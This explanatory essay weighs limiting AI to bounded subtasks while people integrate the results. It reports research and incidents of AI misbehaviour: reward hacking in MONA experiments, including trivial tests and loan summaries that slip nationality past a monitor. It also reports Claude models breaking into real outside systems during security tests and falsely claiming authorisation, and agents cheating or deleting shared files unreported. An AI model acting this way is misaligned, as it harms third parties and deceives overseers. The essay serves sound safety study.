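# Should AI be limited to narrow subtasks while people integrate the results?

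## What does it mean to give AI the subtasks and people the integration?

One proposal for using powerful AI safely is to give it only bounded subtasks, while people divide the task, combine the results and decide what follows. The usual contrast is with an autonomous agent, an AI system that takes a goal, works out the steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Supporters of the proposal hope that an AI which handles only fragments has less room to steer the outcome, and that a person who assembles the fragments will notice when something has gone wrong. The proposal depends mostly on the second hope. If the person cannot notice, the arrangement still takes time and money, and it leaves people overconfident.

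Decomposition means splitting a task into subtasks that workers can do separately. Integration means combining the results into one answer, plan or decision, which includes judging what is missing and how the results relate to each other. The integrator is the person or AI that does this. A subtask is bounded if someone can say in advance what goes into it, what should come out and when it is finished.

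Some kinds of work are easier to divide into subtasks than others. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, rates models by the length of task they can finish, so it had to define what counts as one task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task as a coherent unit of work that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times. The contrasting example is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to somebody who remembers what they already tried. Giving AI the subtasks and people the integration suits the mathematics problems well. With the debugging, someone has to decide where to divide the work, and may separate steps that depend on each other.

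### A pesticide decision

Suppose a regulator has to decide whether farmers can keep using a certain pesticide. The evidence is 400 studies: feeding trials in rats, measurements of residue in food, surveys of farm workers, and field counts of bees. The official in charge uses a general-purpose AI model to extract data from each study (doses, numbers of animals, measured effects), run the statistics, and draft summaries. The official then reads the outputs and decides.

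Extraction here is one short task done 400 times, and anyone can check an answer against the paper it came from. Pooling the 400 results into a single estimate of harm already involves some integration, because someone must choose which studies to include and how much weight to give each one. If the official sets those rules and the AI does the arithmetic, the official is still the integrator, but if the AI sets the rules too, it is doing part of the integration, even though the office's flow chart looks the same. Summaries raise the same problem, because writing one means choosing what to leave out.

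The official still has a lot to do. Before the AI starts, the official has to specify whose harm matters to the decision, at what exposure, and compared with which substitute, since farmers who lose one product may well spray another. These choices determine which numbers the AI should extract from the papers, so data nobody requests will be missing from the results.

Once the results are in, the official has to ask what the 400 studies do not cover. Perhaps none followed children, or none lasted longer than two years. Some studies may not be independent, as when five papers report on the same group of farm workers. The rat trials may point to liver damage at doses far above anything in food while the surveys of farm workers show none, and the official has to work out what that combination means, because no single subtask contains the answer. The official also has to check the results by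 opening original papers, comparing them with the extracted figures, and rerunning the pooled estimate without the studies that the manufacturer paid for. Finally, the official has to decide how much risk to bees or workers is acceptable for how much grain, which evidence alone cannot settle, and then sign and defend that judgement.

### Who splits, who works and who joins

The example contains three jobs: dividing the task, doing the subtasks and combining the results. Several arrangements called human oversight split these jobs between people and AI in quite different ways.

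| Arrangement | Who chooses the split | Who does the pieces | Who joins the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposal | People | AI | People |
| Factored cognition | Each worker, for the question in front of it | Many workers, human or AI | The worker who asked the subquestions |
| Autonomous agent | AI | AI | AI |
| AI plans, a person approves | AI, subject to the person's approval | AI | AI, subject to the person's approval |

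Factored cognition is the idea that many workers can do complex thinking together even if each sees only a small, self-contained piece of the problem. Like the proposal, it divides work into small pieces, but it doesn't reserve any particular role for people.

Having an AI plan and a person approve differs from the proposal, because approving a plan is not the same as making one. The two are easier to confuse because a person has the last word in both. An official who receives a finished draft ruling on the pesticide, in which the AI has already chosen and weighed the studies, sees the considerations the AI included. If nobody has studied the effects on children and the draft doesn't mention that, the official has to think of it unprompted.

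How a task is split also matters, and people can leave that choice to the AI without noticing. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) surveys techniques that improve language models' answers by using more computation on each question, and sorts them partly by who divides the task. When human designers list all the subtasks in advance, results vary less, and the designers can add steps to counter known weaknesses, such as rechecking an answer. However, every input gets the same list. A model that divides the task itself can fit the subtasks to the question, but it may skip a necessary one or add irrelevant ones. Hybrids, in which people write the outline and the model works out the finer steps, are popular. Most offices would probably end up with a hybrid whether they meant to or not. An official who types "extract the toxicity data" leaves part of the decomposition to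 the model, which has to decide what counts as toxicity data.

How the work is divided also determines which problems the integrator has to look for. Yang and colleagues note that errors can spread from earlier steps to later ones when subtasks form a sequence. Subtasks that run in parallel can produce conclusions that don't fit together. The pesticide case involves both arrangements. The 400 extractions run in parallel, then feed the statistics, which feed the summaries, so a misread unit in one table can end up in a fluent sentence.

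### Limits on ability, on assignments and on permissions

"Narrow AI" can refer to what a model is able to do, to what people ask of it, or to what it can reach.

A narrow model lacks abilities beyond its task. A program that can only find numbers in the tables of toxicology papers cannot plan a campaign to keep the pesticide on sale, whatever anyone types into it. A general model given a narrow assignment returns the numbers the official asks for, but it can still plan, persuade and write code, because the assignment is only a request. Narrow permissions limit the consequences of whatever the model does. The regulator's technical staff might let the model read the 400 papers and write to one spreadsheet, with no access to the internet, e-mail or the register of approved products.

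The proposal limits the tasks an AI is assigned. It does not require narrow models, and an office has good reason to prefer a general one, since the same system can extract, calculate and draft. It also does not guarantee narrow permissions, since an office could ask for one table at a time from a model that has access to its staff's passwords. A model in a sealed environment can still have a very broad assignment, such as working out whether to ban the product. Confusing assignments, models and permissions leads to bad inferences. For instance, a demonstration that a specialised model is harmless is weak evidence that a general model is harmless when given a small task.

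The proposal is also a rule for deploying AI, meaning it governs how an organisation uses an existing model. Much of the relevant research is instead about training and supervision. Developers may split a hard question into steps so that people can judge each one, then train a model on those judgements. This work belongs to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on work that people cannot judge unaided. The resulting model may go on to answer whole questions without a human integrator. Conversely, the pesticide office limits its model to single extractions, although the developer trained that model by rewarding success on long projects. Evidence that decomposition works well in training therefore does not establish that the deployment rule is safe, and the training method may still be sound even if the rule fails in some office.

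### When integration is a real safety check

Having people integrate the results is a safety check only if every consequential result goes through a person who can tell bad results from good ones and can change the outcome.

Suppose the figures the AI extracts go straight into a database that regulators in other countries consult. The figures then have consequences before the official sees them, and careful review afterward can't prevent those consequences.

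Telling bad AI output from good is hard, even for simple extraction. Suppose the AI has misread 8 of the 400 studies, and the official compares a random 20 with the originals. There is about a 66 per cent chance that the sample contains none of the 8, which would leave the official falsely reassured. To reduce that chance below 5 per cent, the official would have to check 124 studies, nearly a third of the total. Extraction is also a favourable case, because the right answers are in the original studies. Comparing figures with the originals would not reveal that the AI had used an unsuitable statistical model.

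A person's power to change the outcome depends more on the institution than on the AI. If the pesticide's approval renews automatically unless the official objects by Friday, and the summaries arrive on Thursday evening, the official may see a fault but have no way to act on it.

The step can partly meet every condition and still miss most bad results. Suppose 90 per cent of the bad results reach the official, who recognises half of those and can act on 80 per cent of the ones recognised. The step then stops 36 per cent of the bad results (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8). These figures are invented, but whatever the figures, the step cannot stop a larger share than its weakest condition allows.

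This test doesn't require the person to be the integrator. Someone who approves an AI's plan might meet all of it if the plan is short and easy to verify, while an integrator with 400 summaries to read might not.

### Why confining AI to subtasks is now a choice

Until recently, AI was limited to subtasks in large part because models were too weak to do more. METR tracks their progress by time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI can complete at a given success rate, often 50%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours at the start of 2026. By early March, a newer model had reached about twelve hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

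METR published its next big update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the strongest models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, so the exact figure is uncertain. There is much less doubt that agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

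An organisation that keeps such a model on subtasks therefore leaves some of its abilities unused. OpenAI's current research practice partly resembles the proposal. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's September account of its internal use of AI, describes agents carrying out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy systems. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. But the agents also launch their own subagents, so AI already does some of the splitting. The company also does not treat the arrangement as a lasting limit. It is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes as a system that could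 set its own research questions.

Performance on everyday work is patchier than the time horizons suggest. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of two- to four-hour research tasks without help and fail 75 per cent of complex inference coding tasks. At the research organisation Epoch AI, Hong (2026) tried six models on the organisation's own work tasks for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

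Models are particularly weak at judgement, and integration is largely a matter of judgement. When METR had models design new evaluations for its own research, the staff found none good enough to use. Faisal adds that one recent model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar" on a task where every model had been clearly below it a year before. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it is hard to predict with much confidence how fast the gap will close. Anyone who leaves integration to people only because models do it badly should be ready to hand it over once models do it well. Supporters of the proposal, however, would keep a person in that role for safety reasons even if AI had become better at it.

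## Why would bounded subtasks make AI safer?

Supporters of the proposal think small tasks make AI safer for four main reasons, which concern how far ahead the AI can plan, how well people can check its work, who makes the value judgements, and who acts on the results. People often treat these reasons as one, although each can be wrong even if the others are right.

### Four arguments

One argument for short tasks is that the worst things an AI could do on purpose would take many coordinated steps, such as breaking into a computer system, hiding the break-in and using the access months later. A model that stops after one short task cannot carry out such a series, so an office that assigns only short tasks is protected even if the model has bad aims. The argument assumes that the tasks are separate, that the model keeps to its assignment, and that no single output can do great damage. It also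 assumes that coordination needs memory, which isn't always true. A model with a slight tendency to play down liver damage could do so in all 400 pesticide extractions without remembering any of them, because the same model does every one.

Small outputs are also easier to check. An official can compare one extracted dose with the original table in a minute or two, while nobody can verify a long assessment by reading it. But checking every part will reveal every fault only if each fault in the whole is a fault in some part, which is doubtful. If none of the 400 studies followed children, every extraction can be correct and the assessment will still lack evidence from children.

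Another argument is that bounded subtasks avoid the hard problem of giving a machine the right values. Reading a pesticide dose from a table doesn't require deciding how much harm to bees is acceptable for cheaper grain. People would make all the decisions of that second kind, and the AI would do only work that competent people would do the same way whatever their values. This depends on separating value judgements from technical work, which often isn't possible, as when choosing what to leave out of a summary.

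The remaining argument is that a bad recommendation from an AI does harm only if a person acts on it, and the person can decline. This safeguard works only if the person can recognise a bad recommendation, has the power to refuse it, and can read it without having their judgement distorted. The last condition is a safer assumption for a column of numbers than for a persuasive memo.

The arguments from checking and from human control over action both depend on people telling good results from bad, so they are likely to fail together as AI work gets harder to judge. The argument from short tasks could still hold, because it is about what the AI is able or inclined to do. If it is right, it is probably the most valuable of the four.

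### Services in place of a general agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, gave the fullest statement of the view that AI systems doing bounded tasks can replace a general agent, a model Drexler calls Comprehensive AI Services. Each service delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. Translation is one of Drexler's examples. A superhuman translator might need to know a lot about history and engineering, but its task is still only to translate.

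Drexler argues that protecting itself and acquiring resources help an AI system mainly when its goals are indefinite in scope and reach into the indefinite future. He was answering a picture of AI risk, made familiar by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a single agent improves itself until it far exceeds human ability, then does both because they help with almost any goal. In Drexler's view, a system whose whole task is to produce one bridge design by Friday gains nothing by surviving past that deadline. Activity outside the task also wastes computation, so developers who optimise a service for its task will tend to remove such activity.

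Engineering design shows how bounded subtasks might be combined. One component talks with the client, and another turns what the client wants into technical specifications. Others generate candidate designs, simulate them and score them against the specifications. People and AI reviewers then compare the designs that score well before anyone builds one. No component has the task of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world. Because the full range of services would include developing new services, Drexler concludes that society could get general capabilities without building a general agent, and that such agents would offer "no compelling value".

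This supports bounded tasks more than it supports human integration. Drexler's services include coordinating other services, so AI would do much of the integration. Drexler expects people to want to keep the strategic decisions, because speed matters less in strategy than in missile guidance or financial trading, and an AI that could make an excellent decision could instead offer excellent options. Under time pressure, Drexler writes, a decision maker could scan the options and make "a quick, gut choice". That might be efficient, but it is a poor safety check, because a gut choice won't help if the options are bad.

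Drexler's treatment of medical research has a similar weakness. The worry was that an AI told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap test subjects, unless somebody first managed to define human welfare for it. Drexler answers that many systems would share the work, and that people would oversee investment, experiments on living subjects and clinical use, as the law often already requires. This seems to answer the worry about kidnapping. But Drexler also expects AI to automate managerial tasks, and suggests that models that predict human concerns could direct scarce human attention. A system that decides which research plans deserve a person's attention is making value judgements, even if a person has the final say on each plan it forwards.

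Drexler concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, that advanced services would make dangerous agents easier to build, and that interacting services might together start to behave like an agent.

In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo (2019) agreed that AI services would become superhuman in many ways before any single system did, but thought Drexler underestimated how far services would converge into something like one goal-directed agent. Ngo also argued that Drexler's model might describe the first stage of AI development well but the truly dangerous period less well. In *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, Alexander (2019) found services potentially safer and easier to control, but noted that malicious people could misuse them and that ensuring AI systems optimise for broadly good outcomes would remain hard.

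The prediction about demand now looks weaker than the rest. Developers are building agents for long tasks, partly under competitive pressure, and OpenAI's planned automated researcher could set its own research questions. Developers evidently see value in handing over whole projects, although these are not quite the self-modifying agents Drexler had in mind.

### Judging the steps instead of the results

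A service with a clear role can still be trained only on its results. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, argued against this in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They place machine-learning systems on a spectrum from outcome-based, where developers optimise the whole system for its final results, to process-based, where people divide the task into steps they understand and supervise the reasoning in each one.

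Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, although nobody had deployed one like it before, because they understood its modules and the plan for unfolding them. Stuhlmüller and Byun want people to be able to trust AI for the same reason, so a person can inspect every stage of their process. To work out whether iron supplements would help a particular person, the stages are to clarify the question, search for papers, check whether each one studied similar people and was a randomised trial, discard those that fail, and synthesise the rest.

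They give two reasons to prefer this. For many important tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over thirty years, the results arrive too late to train on. Where results are available, a capable enough system may find that corrupting the measurement is the easiest way to get a high score. A system that isn't rewarded based on the measurement has no reason to corrupt it, which they call "safety by construction".

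Besides checking each subtask, people need to understand how the subtasks fit together. Checking the telescope's modules was useful because engineers had that understanding. When a task has no well-understood procedure, such as deciding whether a new kind of evidence should change a regulator's mind, people can approve each step without knowing whether the steps together answer the question. Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that their own supplement procedure is "far from a great process". They would also let the system, rather than people, divide up the task so that it can handle more work.

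Stuhlmüller and Byun also concede that process-based systems may not stay process-based. A developer can start with meaningful components and then adjust them all to improve the final result. The result improves, but the components stop doing what their labels suggest. Computer vision and language processing both shifted from structured systems to training on the final result. They hope that a process-based system could prevent this by rejecting changes that blur a component's role. A reader objected that the people maintaining the system would have little reason to add such a rule, since they would be under pressure to optimise for the final result.

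### Rewarding only the next step

Scoring each step is not enough if training also rewards the agent for what happens later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind designed a training method, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), to address this problem. Myopic training rewards an AI only for its immediate step, and MONA adds an overseer who judges how useful that step is likely to be later.

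The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Reward hacking is getting a high reward in a way the designer would not have wanted. A multi-step reward hack requires at least two steps, none of which is enough to get the reward alone. These hacks are especially hard to catch because an early step can look harmless or undermine the evaluation of a later one.

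Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that satisfies

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{a}\Big(r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r_{i+1}+\gamma^{2}r_{i+2}+\dots+\gamma^{T-i}r_{T}\big]\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$, $a$ is an action the agent could take there, and $r(s_i,a)$ is the reward for taking it. The terms $r_{i+1}$ to $r_T$ are the rewards the agent goes on to earn, up to the last step $T$, if it keeps following π. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the ways events might unfold, and $\gamma$, a number up to 1, sets how much later rewards count. The part in square brackets makes the agent's choice now depend on everything it expects to earn afterwards. MONA drops that part and puts approval in its place:

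$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{a}\Big(r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)\Big)$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward for the step, and $r^{A}$ is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task.

Each time the agent takes an action, the overseer scores it without using its later consequences. The training algorithm adds this score to any immediate reward and treats the step as a complete episode, so rewards from later steps never reinforce earlier ones. The agent can still learn to do things that pay off much later, such as writing thorough tests before writing a program, but only if the overseer could see in advance why they were a good idea. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent can learn a strategy because it worked, even if no person understands why.

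Farquhar and colleagues prove a corresponding result about incentives. When choosing an action, an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence every later situation and reward, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the current situation, immediate reward and approval. The MONA agent still has a reason to make the current step look better to the overseer than it is.

### Three test environments

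In the first environment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not how well they covered the problem. The code earned reward for the share of those tests it passed, with a penalty for length. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds.

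After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating heavily. Asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less of the measured reward than the ordinary agent, but did better on good tests that neither agent had seen. Both agents had received the same rewards for each step and had tried multi-step hacks during training, but only ordinary training reinforced those hacks.

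The loan environment is closer to the proposal. The model first had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then accepted or rejected the application after reading only the summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the "right" decision 100 per cent of the time and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent. With a reward of 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best possible average reward without using nationality was 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3).

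Over five seeds, the MONA agent came close to 0.4 and the ordinary agent exceeded it. Neither set off the monitor, and penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The ordinary agent had learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers switched only the nationality, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, but the MONA agent's did not.

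This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest form of the argument that short tasks make AI safer. Both tasks were short, and the second could use only what the first passed on, but the model still coordinated across them because training rewarded them together. Short tasks seem to prevent this kind of coordination only if the reward for each task also doesn't depend on later ones.

Camera Dropbox, the third environment, is a toy world on a four-by-four grid. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, where a camera sees it and ends the episode. Each box earns a reward of 1, each step subtracts 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. If the agent blocks the camera with a box, it can get both boxes into the hole and earn the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from the data that the original team released. Ordinary reinforcement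 learning ended with 91.5 per cent reward hacking and 7.7 per cent intended behaviour, while MONA ended with 0.0 and 99.9 per cent respectively. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA from an agent that always cheated, and the agent stopped cheating, so the method can remove reward hacking as well as keep agents from discovering it.

All three environments are small, and the researchers designed them to contain a multi-step hack. They show that the mechanism works where the hack is known, but not how often such hacks arise in long, realistic work. The two environments with language models had only two steps each.

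### The cost in performance

An agent trained with MONA will earn less measured reward than a well-trained ordinary agent, almost by definition. Some of the lost reward would have come from cheating that MONA is designed to prevent, but the rest may have come from good ideas that the overseer doesn't understand. Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging moves in advance would probably have scored it low.

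MONA can still exceed human performance in principle. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval scores equal the long-run value of each action under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. If the scores come from the best possible policy, MONA finds a best possible policy too. But these proofs assume perfect optimisation and an overseer with accurate scores for every action. In January 2025 they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for systems at the time, and advised developers to try better monitoring first. They also warned that ordinary training against a weak monitor can reinforce cheating that the monitor misses.

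Heath also tested approval from an imperfect overseer. He trained two simple classifiers, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval score. The best run had no observed hacking, but only 11.9 per cent intended behaviour, compared with 99.9 per cent under exact approval. The agent mostly failed, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. The result also comes from a single run of 1,536 training steps, whereas the original experiments used about a million. Longer training might restore performance or bring back the hacking.

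### From approved steps to a safe sequence

A sequence of steps can be unsafe even if a competent person has approved each one. In the loan environment, the monitor passed the summaries of both agents, although one agent was discriminating by nationality. The monitor missed this because it checked the summaries for words about nationality, and not for how the next step could use their tone.

The inference does hold if the overseer approves only steps that lead to recoverable situations, meaning situations from which people could still bring the task to an acceptable end. If the task also starts in a recoverable situation, no number of approved steps can lead to disaster. But the overseer then has to judge where each step leads, as well as whether it looks fine in isolation.

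That takes a good deal of foresight. The overseer must predict how later workers, human or AI, will use the output, including any features nobody asked for. They must also work out how the step combines with those already approved, whether anyone could undo it, and whether it would make later steps harder to judge, as blocking the camera did. They need to be right nearly every time. If an overseer wrongly approves 1 per cent of steps and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval in 100 steps is about 63 per cent. Not all of those errors would be serious, but the chance of a serious one grows with the number of steps.

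Under MONA, the overseer doesn't have to uncover a hidden plan spread over several steps, because training gives the agent no reward for completing one. Ordinary foresight about consequences may then be enough, but this isn't guaranteed, because an agent can set up a hack by accident and may have picked up goals from other parts of its training. A single step can also be harmful, so steps have to be smaller than the smallest action that could do unacceptable damage, which might be very small for a very capable system.

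The foresight also has to come from the overseer. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's prediction with a test run. A fixed copy of the model read the summary and made the decision, and the result became the approval score. The hacking came back, with the agent learning to slant its summaries so that the fixed model would decide by nationality without any mention of it. Delegating the prediction to a market could fail in a similar way, since traders might notice the hidden signal and bet on it without telling anyone. An overseer who can't see why a step is useful may therefore lose a good idea by rejecting it, but approving it because similar steps turned out well brings back the incentive that MONA removed.

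The fixed model in that experiment was in much the same position as a human integrator who reads only summaries. People may or may not be harder to steer by tone than Gemini 1.5 Flash was. The office in the pesticide example can't make its model short-sighted by giving it short assignments, because the developer's training already determined how short-sighted it is. If that training rewarded success on long projects, the model may have learned to write summaries that influence whoever reads them next.

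## Does a narrow assignment keep an AI's behaviour narrow?

A narrow assignment is only a request, so what an AI does with it also depends on its permissions and its tendencies, which come largely from training. The pesticide official controls the assignment, has some say over permissions, and can change the tendencies only by picking a different model. Evidence from 2026 suggests that an agent with a bounded task will usually keep to the task's goal but is much less certain to keep to the methods its users had in mind.

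### Security tests that reached real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which examines four cases where its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Each model had to retrieve a piece of secret information, called a flag, from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The task had a clear output and an obvious end, but the runs took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. All four prompts told the model that it had no internet access, although an error in the test environment had left a connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to touch.

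The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, a public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, it described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic later showed other copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received on its own, without the history, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly read its results that way in only three cases, about 1 per cent of its actions. When Anthropic replayed a key moment with stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model said the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from 11 per cent, but went ahead about as often as before.

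After failing on its assigned target, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name. It recognised that the company was real and attacked it anyway, downloading users' data and deleting an account. When Anthropic paused replays to ask whether it had authorisation, the model said yes 75 per cent of the time. When asked who had authorised it, it always admitted that it had no permission.

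The other two models lost their assigned targets partway through. An unreleased research model's target shut down on schedule, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. Each then looked elsewhere for the flag and ended up in a stranger's system. The Opus model had first tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, described the three incidents Anthropic then knew about as closer to operational failures. By September, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned in two ways. The models had interpreted evidence in a biased way to justify continuing, and they had recklessly accepted possible harm to others for the sake of the task. Anthropic found no coordination with other agents, no attempt to hide evidence, and no goal beyond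 the exercise.

That last finding partly supports Drexler's view of bounded tasks, but Mythos 5 also sought resources, which Drexler expected mainly from systems with indefinite goals. It searched for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, which it needed to register an account. A system that must finish a bridge design by Friday has no reason to keep itself running after that, but it might still have a reason to use somebody else's computers before the deadline.

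These cases are a poor guide to how often such behaviour occurs. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The task was an attack, and the models ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, so Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so those rates are probably higher than in normal work. The models took these actions only while saying, correctly, that all or part of the situation was fake.

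The tendency also appears outside hacking exercises. Anthropic gave its models software and data-engineering tasks that they could not complete without probing the boundary of a simulated sandbox, the sealed environment in which they worked. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none.

### How often agents cheat on bounded tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations. It defined cheating as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to reach the task's goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 12.6 per cent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. The models often failed to admit it afterwards.

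The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It ran 20 models through 25 scenarios of more ordinary work and measured the share of runs in which the agent cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

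| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Every model got the same assignments, yet the highest rate is nearly eighty times the lowest. The confidence intervals are wide (1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5), so the order among the best models is uncertain, but the gap between the best and worst is far too large to be noise. If these rates carried over to the 400 pesticide extractions, the official could expect about 3 cheated results from the best model and about 250 from the worst. The rates probably wouldn't carry over exactly, since reading a dose from a table offers fewer ways to cheat than managing a shared computer system.

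Complaints from users suggest that most overstepping does little damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, which an AI classifier sorted by type and severity. The classifier labelled 43 per cent as overeagerness and about 7 per cent as unauthorised access. It rated 79 per cent of the reports as negligible or minor and 3.4 per cent as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and they can't be used to calculate how often agents misbehave without a count of the tasks that went well.

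### Training on one narrow task

Organisations often fine-tune a model, meaning they train it further on examples of one kind of work, and this can change its behaviour in unrelated areas. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also began giving harmful or hostile answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. The fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o did so about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model almost never did. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in one of the open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

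Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had asked for in order to learn about security, and neither had the broad effect. The second control is more informative because its code had the same kinds of flaws and only the apparent purpose was different. One common explanation is that the model learns what sort of character would slip flaws into someone's program without telling them, then acts like that character elsewhere. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. Both explanations could be true, but erosion alone doesn't explain why equally narrow training on secure code was harmless.

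The changed behaviour can also pass to another model through data that looks harmless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers repeated the insecure-code training on GPT-4.1 and had the resulting model write sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned. This might endanger a developer who trains the next model on such figures, but not an official who only reads them.

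Cheating seems to generalise in a similar way, though less reliably. Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat more on its training tasks, then put it in a simplified simulation of a cyberattack. The variant carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while none of eight production models did. But *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that didn't become egregiously misaligned after learning to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, without being told that the cheats existed. It also summarises work by Taylor and colleagues (2025), who trained models on toy conversations in which the assistant cheats. The cheating spread to new tasks, but only some of the models became misaligned in other ways.

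Narrow training sometimes changes a model's behaviour broadly, and it is still hard to predict when. If the pesticide office fine-tuned a model on its own past extractions, it would need to test the model on more than extractions to find out what else had changed.

### Many limited agents working together

Even if each agent keeps to its task, a group of agents may be able to do things that no member can do alone. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of limited agents. In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One coordinates the work and writes up the results, a second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth analyses trends.

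Tomašev and colleagues expect costs to favour general systems made up of many narrow agents, since a cheap specialist is good enough for most jobs and shared communication standards make it easier for agents to find and use each other. A general system that formed this way might go unrecognised for some time, because no single developer would have built it or tested it as a whole. The researchers also describe a network of AI agents that sets its own objectives and hires human experts for narrow tasks. This reverses the proposal, since people do the subtasks and AI integrates the results.

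A supporter of the proposal could reply that fixed interfaces prevent all this. If each agent accepts one kind of input, returns one kind of output and cannot contact anyone else, it has no way to find partners or take on new kinds of work. Tomašev and colleagues partly agree, saying that agents unable to communicate would remain isolated.

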